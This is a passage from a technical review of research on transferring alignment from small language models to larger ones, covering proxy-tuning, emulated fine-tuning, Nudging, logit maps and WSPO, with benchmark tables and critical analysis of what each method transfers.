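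Suppose direct alignment would have given the large model probabilities of 0.75, 0.05 and 0.20. The errors e are about 0.62, 0.56 and 0. These are not especially small, but the first two are almost equal and the third belongs to a less likely choice, so the KL divergence is only 0.03 nats. The transferred model is therefore a good substitute for the directly aligned one.

In the content example, the small base model's answer was only a guess. Alignment training happened to push it towards the wrong answer, perhaps because that answer is a popular belief that sounds more natural in an assistant's voice. The large base model gave the right answer a probability of 90%, and transfer reduces this to 50%. If direct alignment would have left it at 90%, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats, about 14 times the figure in the style example.

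The shifts in the content example were smaller. The right answer's log-probability changed by 1.6 nats and the wrong answer's by 0.6, while the greeting's changed by 1.9 and the extra question's by 2.1. So we can't tell from the size of a small model's shift whether the shift is safe to transfer. That depends on whether the large model would have changed in the same way, which seems likely for a greeting and unlikely for a guess at a fact the large model already knows.

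In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the large model's knowledge led to the right answer because alignment hardly changed the small model's relative preference between the two cities. To preserve knowledge in transfer, alignment training must leave the small model's relative preference nearly unchanged between answers it cannot tell apart. Ordinary alignment training does not ensure this, because it rewards the answers evaluators prefer, whether or not the small model understands them.

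### How errors add up over a response

An alignment shift for a whole response is the sum of the shifts for its tokens. If the assistant style affects 20 tokens in a 250-token answer, and the small model's alignment favours the polished wording by 2 nats at each, the total shift favours a polished answer over an unpolished one by 40 nats, a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Now suppose that at each of the other 230 positions, the small model's shift differs from the large model's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. If these errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √230, or about 4.5 nats. That is too small to reverse a preference of 40 nats, so the broad style still transfers.

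The transferred shift is much less reliable for a difference in content between two equally polished answers. Suppose direct alignment would favour a correct answer over an incorrect one by 2 nats, or a factor of 7. If the two answers use different wording throughout, each has its own random error, and the difference between these errors has a standard deviation of about 6.4 nats. If the errors follow a bell curve, the transferred shift would favour the incorrect answer about 38% of the time. The large base model might still produce the correct answer from its own knowledge, but the transferred shift would contribute mostly noise.

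Assuming independence may be too generous. Suppose the small model's shift consistently favours one kind of answer, such as a simpler explanation of a subject it has only partly learned, by 0.3 nats per token more than the large model's would. Over 230 tokens this adds up to 69 nats, more than the whole preference for assistant style.

Testing whether answers look helpful would therefore measure the part of transfer that is most likely to work. A model's answers could score well on tone and structure even if its preferences between equally fluent answers were close to random. Hamidieh and colleagues found a related gap between scores and behaviour. When they combined models trained with DPO, the combined model recovered most of the reward gain of a directly trained model. But its behaviour was closer to the directly trained model's than the untrained reference model's was in only 13 of 32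 cases.

### What would support the third premise

Computing both shifts in the same contexts and showing that they match would directly support the third premise. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) does half of this. Like the token counts for chat models, it compares a trained model with its base on prefixes from the trained model's own answers. A test of transfer would add a smaller trained model and its base from the same family. At every position, it would compare the small and large shifts across all likely next tokens, after removing any constant difference between them.

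The answers should come from the directly aligned large model, because the error identity averages over that model's responses. Using the small model's answers would test the shift on text that the small model is likely to produce, but the large model may word the same point differently.

The wording of a response may matter. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward models, using the same data and the same starting models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit rewards relied more on the particular tokens in a response and were usually worse at ranking answers that had been paraphrased or translated. In theory, raising the implicit reward of one response can lower that of another with the same meaning. On mathematics and code, however, the implicit rewards did as well as the ordinary reward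 models or better.

The effect may also be modest. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO's implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate than an ordinary reward model, and at worst 7% less accurate, in five tests on unfamiliar kinds of data. But accuracy here measures only how often the reward picks the better of two answers. Transfer also needs the size of the shift to be right, and a reward can rank most pairs correctly while being several nats off.

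The test should measure the correlation for content words separately from greetings and connectives, since a high average could come entirely from style. It should also use the same alignment data and method at both sizes, because otherwise a mismatch might come from different training rather than different size.

Some mismatch would remain even then, because two training runs on the same model do not give identical results. When Hamidieh and colleagues repeated reinforcement learning with a different random seed, the second run's reward gain differed from the first by a median of 12%, and for DPO the difference was 17%. A useful test would therefore compare the first large model's shift with both the small model's shift and that of a second large model trained the same way. If the small model's shift were nearly as close a match as the second large model's, that would be strong evidence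 for the premise.

A further check would use answers written by the transferred model itself. If transfer makes a rare, bad response common, that response would appear in these answers even if it never appears in the directly aligned model's answers.

Both the test and the comparison need a large model that someone has already aligned directly, and transfer is supposed to make that step unnecessary. Researchers can therefore run them only at sizes where direct alignment is feasible. Applying the result to a still larger model requires assuming that the match holds as the gap in size grows.

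## Carrying only the style changes to another model

The premise that alignment changes small and large models in the same way is most plausible for style. A developer could therefore try to extract the stylistic part of a small model's alignment and transfer only that to another model. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried this between two sizes of Llama 2 in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. Other researchers have gotten assistant-like answers from base models by adjusting token probabilities with handwritten rules, or by letting a small chat model supply an occasional word.

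### Retraining only the output layer

A language model predicts the next token in two stages. Its transformer layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The output layer, a single matrix W, multiplies h to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which the program then converts to a probability. Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by changing W alone. They reason that changing W can affect the style of the tokens the model chooses but not how it relates the words in a text to one another, because the transformer layers do that.

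To extract this knowledge, they freeze the base model and add an adjustable matrix ΔW to its output layer, so that its logits become (W + ΔW)h. They train ΔW by distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's probabilities. Both models read the same text, and training makes the following sum over its tokens as small as possible:

Σ KL(P_aligned ‖ P_adjusted base)

Chen and colleagues avoided ordinary fine-tuning because outside examples might teach the base model things that the aligned model had never learned.

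They trained on about 3,100 questions from four benchmarks: GSM8K, TruthfulQA, ToxiGen (for toxic language) and AdvBench (for harmful requests). They then tested on other questions from the same four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and of truthful, informative answers on TruthfulQA:

| Model | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: new output layer | GSM8K: aligned | TruthfulQA: base | TruthfulQA: new output layer | TruthfulQA: aligned |
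|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 33 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 40 | 65 | 74 |

The new output layer was enough to make both Llama 2 models refuse harmful requests. On AdvBench, a GPT judge gave its worst harm rating to 66% of the 7B base model's answers and 80% of the 13B base model's, but to none after the change. For Mistral, the rate fell from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the aligned version. The gains in mathematics were smaller, from a quarter of the full improvement for Mistral to about 60% for Llama 2 13B.

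One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The Llama 2 base model just added the three prices. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but then added them up to $894 instead of $694. The aligned model got the sum right. The new layer evidently gave the base model a step-by-step format for arithmetic it could already do, but it did not make the arithmetic more reliable.

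The new layer also brought the KL divergence from the aligned model close to zero for roughly the first ten tokens of a response, but a gap remained in later tokens. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that refusals depend mostly on their opening words.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare the method to probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier on a model's hidden states to find out what information they contain. They see no reason why knowledge should count as superficial only if a linear layer can read it out. The objection seems right, and the definition could include too much as well as too little. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million entries, so retraining it could change not only greetings but also which facts the model states, by raising a fact that was present in the hidden state but that the old layer ranked too low. Conversely, the 13 parameters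 that Morris and colleagues trained for school mathematics would count as deep, since they act on earlier layers. Chen and colleagues have therefore measured how much of alignment a model can achieve by reading its final hidden state differently, which overlaps with style but isn't the same.

### A map learned at 7B and applied at 13B

The matrix ΔW is useless to a larger model, whose hidden states have a different length and meaning. However, all Llama 2 models share a vocabulary, so Chen and colleagues learned a second matrix, M, that works on logits:

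aligned logits − base logits ≈ M × top-k(base logits)

The top-k function keeps the k highest logits and sets the rest to zero. M can learn, for instance, that when the base model is about to open an answer with "##", a heading mark, the chat model would use "To" instead. M's only information about the user's question comes from the base model's candidate tokens.

This differs from adding a small model's alignment shift to a large model. Once the developer has M, neither 7B model has to run, and the correction depends on what the 13B model was about to write. A factual error from the small model should therefore be less likely to override the large model's knowledge.

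A larger k makes the input more informative, because the remaining tokens are more likely to include the one the aligned model would choose. But when Chen and colleagues gave the 7B and 13B base models 1,000 identical inputs, the patterns in their logits matched less well as k grew. They attribute this to low-ranked tokens, whose logits are close to random noise. In a trial on ToxiGen, a map trained on 7B logits predicted tokens more accurately at both sizes as k rose to about 500. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off on 7B logits and fell on 13B logits.

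These are the results when they applied the 7B map to Llama 2 13B:

| What Llama 2 13B received | GSM8K | Harmful answers | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| LIMA-style tuning | 11.4% | 82% | 51% |
| The URIAL prompt | 17.7% | 5% | 50% |
| The map from 7B | 16.8% | 0% | 55% |
| Its own new output layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Full alignment (the chat model) | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

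The map removed the harmful answers and closed about 40% of the gap to the chat model on GSM8K and two thirds of the gap on TruthfulQA. Moving the map from the 7B model to the 13B model seems to have lost little. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues found that it gave 72% of the gain from a new output layer on the 7B model it came from, and 64% on the 13B model. Most of the shortfall therefore came from working with logits instead of hidden states.

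But the URIAL prompt did about as well without an aligned 7B model. The prompt's 0.9-point lead on GSM8K is within sampling error, as is the map's 5-point lead on TruthfulQA, which was measured on only 100 questions. LIMA-style tuning also brought TruthfulQA to 51%, which suggests that most of the rise comes from answering like an assistant at all. The methods clearly differed only on harmful requests. The LIMA data includes few refusals, and the model tuned on it gave harmful answers as often as before.

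The comparison also favours the map because it was trained on the chat model's probabilities for hundreds of AdvBench requests and 1,000 GSM8K problems, while the prompt and the LIMA data were general. The tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a map that refused too readily could still have scored well on safety. More importantly, Chen and colleagues tried transfer only within Llama 2, to a model less than twice as large. Their Mistral and Qwen results come from retraining each model's output layer separately.

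The map did repair a damaged model better than the prompt. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a small dataset that gives the assistant a new identity, a method known to break safety training. The share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 96%. Adding the map cut it to 8% and lowered general knowledge scores by only a point. With the URIAL prompt, 93% of the answers were still harmful.

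Some researchers have transferred style changes across much larger gaps through the hidden states. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a linear map plus a constant can translate a small model's hidden states into those of a large one. If so, it can also translate a steering vector, a direction that produces some behaviour when added to the hidden states. *VERS* (2026) applied this idea to a direction that makes a 1.7B Qwen3 model reason more briefly and express less doubt. The translated direction had the same two effects on every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235B. However, the researchers had to fit a map and tune the steering strength for each large model, so the method needs access to the large model's hidden states.

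### Rules written by hand

Even if alignment changes few tokens, working out which ones to change could be difficult. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example of a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. Finding the other 5%, and the better moves to play there, could be very complicated. To test whether chat is simpler than chess, they wrote an alignment shift by hand. At each step, a program adds these scores to the log-probabilities of the Llama 2 7B base model and rescales:

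- The end-of-text marker gets 0.06 for every token in the response so far.
- Fifteen tokens get fixed scores, including −5 for "I", −6 for "should" and +1 for an exclamation mark.
- Every token that the response already contains gets −1.5.

A score of −5 divides a token's probability by about 150 before rescaling. After 100 tokens, the first rule multiplies the probability of stopping by about 400.

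An AI judge preferred this model's answers to those of a LIMA-tuned Llama 2 7B in 24.4% of comparisons, where equally good models would score 50%. The plain base model won 2.4%. All three rules contributed, since leaving out any one lowered the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

The rules work without any information about the instruction, apparently because the base model can already match answers to instructions. When Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the LIMA answers with the instructions removed, it won 43.3% of comparisons with the model trained on both. The base model also gave the answer to an instruction a higher probability than a random other answer 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned model did. Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instructions paired with answers, which would make these results less surprising. But OLMo 7B, whose developers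 did not intentionally include such examples, had almost the same win rate after training on answers alone.

The rules don't depend on the weights of Llama 2 7B, so anyone could apply them to a 70B model, although Hewitt and colleagues tested them only at 7B. They also fall far short of full alignment, since the model still lost about three in four comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of their three printed sample answers really good. Such rules would also be a poor way to make a model safe. They penalize "I" because base models use the word to refuse harmless requests, but the penalty would also suppress "I cannot" after a harmful request.

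A small trained model can do better than fixed scores. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-model Control*, attached a model of only 110 million parameters to a frozen Llama 2 7B. They trained the small model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers so that its logits, added to those of Llama 2 7B, would produce the example answers. Then they added the same small model's logits to those of other base models. The table gives win rates against DaVinci003, with GPT-4 as judge:

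| Base model | Alone | With the 110M model | After its own LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.2% | 30.4% | 68.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.3% | 39.0% | 75.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.6% | 49.8% | not run |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 33.3% | 79.9% |

The win rate rose with the size of the Llama 2 model, even though the addition stayed the same. A model with 110 million parameters stores very little knowledge, so it probably contributed manner and format while the larger model supplied the content. However, training each model directly with LoRA worked much better. For the 13B model, the small addition gave a little under half of LoRA's improvement.

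Wu and colleagues also compared alignment shifts at two model sizes, a comparison needed to test the premise behind transfer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on the same data and computed both models' shifts over one answer about the northern lights. At each position, they took the 100 tokens that the tuned 13B model scored highest and sorted them by how much training had raised their scores. The 7B model's shifts followed a similar order. This is encouraging, but the two model sizes are close, and a similar order on a heat map does not show that the shifts match in magnitude or that they match on the words that carry content.

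### Nudging a large model with a small one

Fei and colleagues found that base models tend to give their top choice a low probability where alignment changes the token, and they built their method, Nudging, on this finding. The large base model writes the answer until the probability of its top choice falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then takes the question and the answer so far and supplies the next word, and the base model continues from there. If the small model would finish the answer within 16 tokens, the program uses that ending and stops.

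They tested three pairs of models on 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge, without worked examples in the prompt. These are the average scores:

| Large base and small aligned model | Large base alone | Small aligned alone | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
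| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The small model usually supplied only about 10% of the tokens, and about 5% for Gemma 2. Most of these were formatting marks or transitions such as "Great" and "Here", while the base model wrote most of the facts and reasoning. On open-ended requests, GPT-4o rated the nudged models about as highly as the large aligned ones. The nudged models also answered harmful requests much more safely than the base models did.

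The nudged Llama 2 narrowly beats its own chat model only because of two symbolic puzzles. In one, the model has to work out which way up a coin ends after several people have or haven't flipped it, and the large chat model tended to answer that the chance was 50%. In the other, the model has to give the last letters of several words. Without these two tasks, the chat model averages 61.6 and the nudged model 60.0, which is still impressive for an unaligned 70B model.

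Nudging worked less well with Llama 3. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 73.3% alone but 68.5% when it nudged the 70B base model. The aligned 70B model scored 82.8%. Fei and colleagues explain that Meta's post-training for Llama 3 deliberately strengthened skills such as mathematics and coding. The small aligned model was therefore better at these tasks than the large base model, which wrote most of the answer. If alignment training adds more than style, a few words from the small model can't transfer everything it adds.

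Yang and colleagues used Nudging with the same two Llama 3 models to test their hypothesis about stylistic openings. Most of the nudges came early, and a few were enough to lower the base model's branching factor. Together with the GSM8K scores, this suggests that openings from an aligned model can make a base model write as confidently as the aligned model without making it as accurate.

The method can also fail as a safety measure when the model is confident. Gan, Li and Luo (2026) point out in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* that a model that is sure how to continue a harmful answer never becomes uncertain enough to trigger the safer model. They are concerned with models fine-tuned for a specialised field, which can, for instance, write malware with high confidence.

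Gan and colleagues also measured how such guidance affects ability, using BlendIn, a related method that mixes the two models' probabilities according to their confidence. When Qwen3 8B guided Mathstral, a 7B mathematics model, GSM8K accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. Most of the wrong answers contained the correct number, but the guide had continued the text past the point where Mathstral would have stopped, and the scoring program picked up a later number. Three other guides lowered accuracy by only about three points each. Even a simple decision, such as when to stop, can therefore transfer badly between some models.

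### What a small aligned model adds

The choice of small model made little difference to Nudging in some tests. Fei and colleagues found that nudging the same Gemma 2 base model with larger aligned models hardly improved its scores, whereas using a larger base model helped a great deal. Gemma 2 27B scored between 64% and 67% on general knowledge with nudges from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B Chat or OLMo 7B Instruct. On GSM8K, though, it scored 74.6%, 65.3% and 43.3% with the same three models, so the choice mattered more when the answer required step-by-step reasoning.

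A prompt does not need an aligned model when it runs. On open-ended requests with Llama 2 70B, the URIAL prompt scored 4.39 out of 5 and Nudging scored 4.24. For Gemma 2 and OLMo, the two methods scored within 0.04 points of each other. Nudging did better on the 11 benchmarks, averaging 57.9 for Llama 2 against 46.6 for the prompt, but more than half of this gap came from the same two symbolic puzzles. On general knowledge, the prompt scored 6.5 points higher.

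Generic style therefore seems easy to move to a larger model, and a developer hardly needs a small aligned model to do it. The same is largely true of obvious refusals, since the URIAL prompt alone cut Llama 2 13B's harmful answers to 5%. But a fixed prompt is less adaptable. URIAL made OLMo 7B treat harmless questions as unsafe, and the model got every coin-flip question wrong.

A small trained model may be more useful for a specific behaviour that is hard to describe in a prompt. Wu and colleagues taught all the models in their experiment facts about invented authors, then trained a small model to stop Llama 2 7B from repeating some of them. When they added the small model to Llama 2 13B, the overlap between the larger model's answers and the forbidden facts fell from 1.00 to 0.00, while overlap with the facts it was supposed to keep stayed at 0.97. But on questions about real authors,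 which it was also supposed to keep answering, overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.89 to 0.77.

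## Carrying the whole alignment shift to a larger model

A developer who transfers everything that alignment changed in the small model does not have to decide which parts of the shift are style. The transfer also tests fairly directly the premise that alignment changes both sizes in the same way. If it does, the large base model plus the small model's shift should behave like a directly aligned large model. Only some of the experiments include such a model for comparison.

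### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues ran the first of these tests on three model families: Llama 2 (7B and 70B), Falcon (7B and 180B), and Llama 1 (7B and 65B). They added the small model's shift to the large base model, which they call up-scaling, and the large model's shift to the small base model, which they call down-scaling. Down-scaling has little practical use, since anyone who can do it already has the large aligned model, but it shows what the large model's shift contains.

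Each combination answered 256 prompts from conversations published by Anthropic, mostly everyday requests, and 256 from ELI5, a Reddit forum for questions about science, history and daily life. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and rated helpfulness by estimating the probability that a very critical user would be completely satisfied. Mitchell and colleagues then rescaled the results so that the small aligned model scores 0 and the large aligned model scores 1.

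If the two shifts were identical, up-scaling would reproduce the large aligned model and score 1 for both factuality and helpfulness. Down-scaling would reproduce the small aligned model and score 0 for both. These are the actual scores:

| Family and prompts | Factuality: up-scaled | Factuality: down-scaled | Helpfulness: up-scaled | Helpfulness: down-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, Anthropic | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
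| Llama 1, ELI5 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, Anthropic | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2, ELI5 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Falcon, Anthropic | 0.58 | −2.39 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Falcon, ELI5 | 0.58 | −1.53 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Published average | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The factuality scores support the superficial alignment hypothesis. On average, up-scaling achieved two thirds of the accuracy improvement of a large aligned model, even though the alignment was done only at 7B. On the Anthropic prompts, the up-scaled Llama 2 did slightly better than Llama 2 70B Chat. The large base model evidently had the facts already, and the shift from a small model was enough to make it state them when asked.

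The helpfulness scores are evidence against the idea that alignment shifts small and large models equally. Up-scaling achieved less than a third of the improvement, while down-scaling achieved nearly three quarters with a base model of only 7B. Helpfulness therefore depended mostly on the size of the model that was aligned. This is a particular problem for the style reading, because a small model's shift should be best at supplying answers in a form that satisfies the user. The large model's shift must contain something useful that the small model's shift lacks.

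A slight mismatch between the combined models wouldn't explain the pattern, even though it could make answers worse in general, because down-scaling combines mismatched models too. Chance also seems unlikely to explain it, because down-scaling was ahead on helpfulness in all six comparisons. But the differences behind the rescaled scores may be small. For Llama 2 on ELI5, every helpfulness score that Mitchell and colleagues plotted lies between about 75 and 82 out of 100, so 0.40 of the gap is less than three points.

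The average for down-scaled factuality is also misleading. The six results average −0.35, and the published average of 0.31 can be reproduced only by counting the two negative Falcon results as zero. With the 180B model's shift, the small Falcon made far more errors than the small chat model alone. Mitchell and colleagues ran the 180B models at reduced precision for this test, which may have contributed to the errors. In the Llama families, by contrast, the large shift made the small base model more accurate, so not all of the factuality gain came from the size of the base model.

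Only the Llama 2 and Falcon results compare transfer with direct alignment of the same large base model. The Llama 1 comparison is looser because it uses a 33B Vicuna chat model, as there was no 65B version.

GPT-4's counts of errors are not fully reliable either. Mitchell and colleagues asked crowd workers and GPT-4 whether each of 100 answers contained a factual error, and the two agreed on 61%. Since GPT-4 found errors in about half of the answers, guessing would have produced agreement near 50%. Mitchell and colleagues then checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. If GPT-4 was right whenever it agreed with the crowd workers, it was right about 91% of the time overall, which is good enough for averages over hundreds of answers. When they asked GPT-4 to judge helpfulness, they also reminded it that longer responses are not necessarily better.

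The up-scaled model usually gave almost the same probabilities as the small chat model, with large differences at only a few tokens. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of these tokens was a digit in the calorie count. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts this pattern, in which the small model supplies the style and the large one corrects the facts.

Because the small chat model usually chooses the same token as the three-model combination, it can write a few tokens ahead while the base models only check them. This shortcut raised the combination's speed on the Anthropic prompts from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second. Llama 2 70B Chat produced 9.3 without it, but could presumably use a similar shortcut.

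The 7B model's alignment shift contributed very little in programming. On the HumanEval test, Llama 2 70B solved 20.7% of the problems without alignment and 22.0% with the 7B shift, while the directly aligned 70B model solved 28.0%. The paper's headline figure, that up-scaling closes 84% of the gap between the 7B and 70B chat models, depends on multiplying the difference between the two *base* models by 1.5. The multiplier exaggerates what the larger model knows, so the extra gain doesn't come from alignment. Without it, up-scaling closes about 61% of the gap, mostly because it starts with a better base model.

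Mitchell and colleagues also tried transferring a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B only to be helpful and another only to be harmless, then mixed the two shifts in varying proportions. At the same rate of harmful answers, the 70B base model with the mixture added gave more helpful answers than the 7B model did. A developer could therefore adjust how cautious a large model is without retraining it. They did not train a 70B model directly on the same data, so it is unclear how much better that would have worked.

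### Proxy-tuning

Liu and colleagues called the same formula proxy-tuning and tested it on standard benchmarks. They added the shift between Llama 2 7B and its chat version to the 13B and 70B base models, with no example answers in the prompt. The table gives the win rate on open-ended instructions from AlpacaFarm, accuracy on GSM8K, the share of toxic continuations on ToxiGen, and two scores from TruthfulQA, one for multiple-choice questions and one for the share of written answers that are both truthful and informative. All figures are percentages.

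| Llama 2 model | AlpacaFarm | GSM8K | Toxic | TruthfulQA: choice | TruthfulQA: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B base | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| 13B base with 7B shift | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B Chat | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B base with 7B shift | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
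| 70B Chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 91.1% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13B, and 88.1% at 70B. These comparisons use a directly aligned large model, but the percentages are easy to misread because the gap starts from a base model that barely answers questions without examples or a helpful prompt. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone would close about 87% of the gap at 13B and 76% at 70B.

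A stricter measure uses the 7B chat model as the baseline, since the developer already has it. Transfer recovered about 70% of the improvement from 7B Chat to 70B Chat on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM8K and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. For the improvement from 7B Chat to 13B Chat, the figures were 19%, 36% and 26%. Transfer is still useful, because it did at least as well as the small chat model on nearly every measure. But where the large chat model clearly beat the small one, the small model's shift usually recovered less than half of the difference.

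The 32.0% score on GSM8K is low even for this base model. Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted curve puts Llama 2 70B at 44% on these problems after training on only 100 worked examples. The base model could therefore already do much of this arithmetic, but the 7B shift did not bring out that ability. This result is consistent with the view that alignment elicits abilities the base model already has, but not with the idea that any model's shift can elicit them.

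In written answers to TruthfulQA questions, the 70B model with the transferred shift was truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for 70B Chat, and was almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving a model's weights alone may preserve its knowledge better than direct training. That may be true, but 70B Chat scored nine points higher on the multiple-choice questions, which is evidence against it.

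To find out what the shift changes, Liu and colleagues compared the 13B base model's token probabilities with and without it. In TruthfulQA answers, the tokens that gained most included "Here", "Additionally" and "While", along with "common", as in "is a common myth", and "provide", as in "I cannot provide". In mathematics, the shift raised the probability of the tokens the model generated by an average of 13.1 percentage points on the left side of equations, which sets out the calculation, and 5.6 points on the right side, which gives the result.

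They conclude that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style rather than knowledge. The mathematics result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has written "16 − 3 =" probably already gives the next number a probability close to 1, which leaves little room for an increase. The analysis also covers only the effect of the 7B shift on the 13B model. Aligning the 13B model directly might have changed other tokens.

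Liu and colleagues also multiplied the shift by factors between 0.2 and 2. On TruthfulQA, truthfulness kept rising with the factor, but informativeness peaked at 0.4. They suspect that larger factors made the model decline to answer too often. Applying the full shift is therefore not necessarily best, even within the same model family.

Their experiments with narrower training give a clearer idea of what transfers. They trained Llama 2 7B on 88,000 trivia questions or on the GSM8K training set, added each shift to the 70B base model, and trained the 70B model directly for comparison:

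| Training | 7B, direct | 70B with 7B shift | 70B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 55.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| School mathematics | 40.6% | 53.9% | 67.9% |

For trivia, transfer achieved about 95% of the improvement from 7B to 70B. The 70B model presumably knew the answers already, and the training mainly taught it to give them in the short form that the test accepts. In mathematics, transfer achieved only about half of the improvement. The missing half must be something other than format, because more than 99.7% of the solutions put the final answer after four hash signs, as the training examples did.

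Transfer worked worst when the small model's training had taught it a lot. Code Llama 7B is Llama 2 7B after much more training on code. Liu and colleagues added the shift from that training to the 13B and 70B base models and tested each on two sets of programming problems. Only one of the four results was better than Code Llama 7B alone, and the 70B combination solved 70.7% of one set, compared with 89.2% for the directly trained 70B version. Code Llama's training is additional pretraining, not alignment, so these results don't count against the hypothesis. But they suggest that the more new skill a shift contains, the less a developer gains by moving it to a larger model.

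### Training a strong model on a weak model's shift

Both methods so far need the small models every time the large one writes an answer. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by training the large model to have the small model's shift. Their method, weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO), makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a set of prompts and responses:

(1 / length of y) × (γ × strong shift(y | x) − weak shift(y | x))²

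The strong shift is the log-probability that the large model gives response y during training, minus the log-probability it gave y at the start. The loss is zero when the strong shift equals the weak shift divided by γ. In the main chat experiments γ is 0.1, so the training target is a shift ten times as large as the small model's.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a 1.5B Qwen2 model write summaries of 20 to 30 tokens, then transferred the whole shift to the 7B base model. The 7B model kept to the limits about as reliably as one trained directly on the same reward, and a 0.5B source also gave a strong signal. A program checked the lengths, so the result didn't depend on a judge's taste, but a length limit is almost purely a matter of format.

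For chat, they used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding prompts on which GPT-4o mini compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. They trained the small models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data, and transferred the resulting shift. They also ran DPO directly on the large models. The figures are win rates in percent:

| Small and large model | Small: before and after DPO | Large: before | Large: after its own DPO | Large: after transfer |
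|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5B and 7B, fine-tuned on public chat data | 0.9, 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2-Instruct, 1.5B and 7B | 2.4, 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2-Instruct, 0.5B and 7B | no improvement | 39.7 | 39.3 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 1B and 8B | 12.6, 11.2 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 |

Alignment improved a small model by 1.6 points, and transferring that shift to a large model improved the large one by almost ten. Transferring the shifts from two small models that had gained nothing or got slightly worse still improved a large model by 5 and 9 points.

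In all four rows, the shift covers only the last step of alignment, and both models had already learned to behave as assistants. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues transferred the whole of alignment, training the 7B base model with the shift between the 1.5B base model and Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The win rate rose from 7.7% to 9.3%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had aligned directly, scored 39.7%, so transfer achieved about 5% of the gain from direct alignment.

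This result has received much less attention than the jump to 49.6%, but it is more relevant to the superficial alignment hypothesis. If alignment mostly selects a format, transferring the complete shift should have helped more. Zhu and colleagues interpret the small gain as a sign that supervised fine-tuning has to supply a lot of high-quality knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of the hypothesis.

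Other explanations are possible. The 1.5B Instruct model won only 2.4% of its own comparisons, so its shift may have had little to offer on prompts this hard. The result also comes from a single run whose strength setting is not stated. Liu and colleagues got far better results on AlpacaFarm, where transferring a complete shift raised Llama 2 70B from 3.7% to 88.0%. But even the 7B chat model scored 82.5% there, so any competent assistant seems to do well on AlpacaFarm, while Arena-Hard requires more. The results of the two studies are therefore reasonably consistent, and suggest that a complete shift can turn a base model into an assistant but not an especially good one.

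### Why a weak signal produced a large gain

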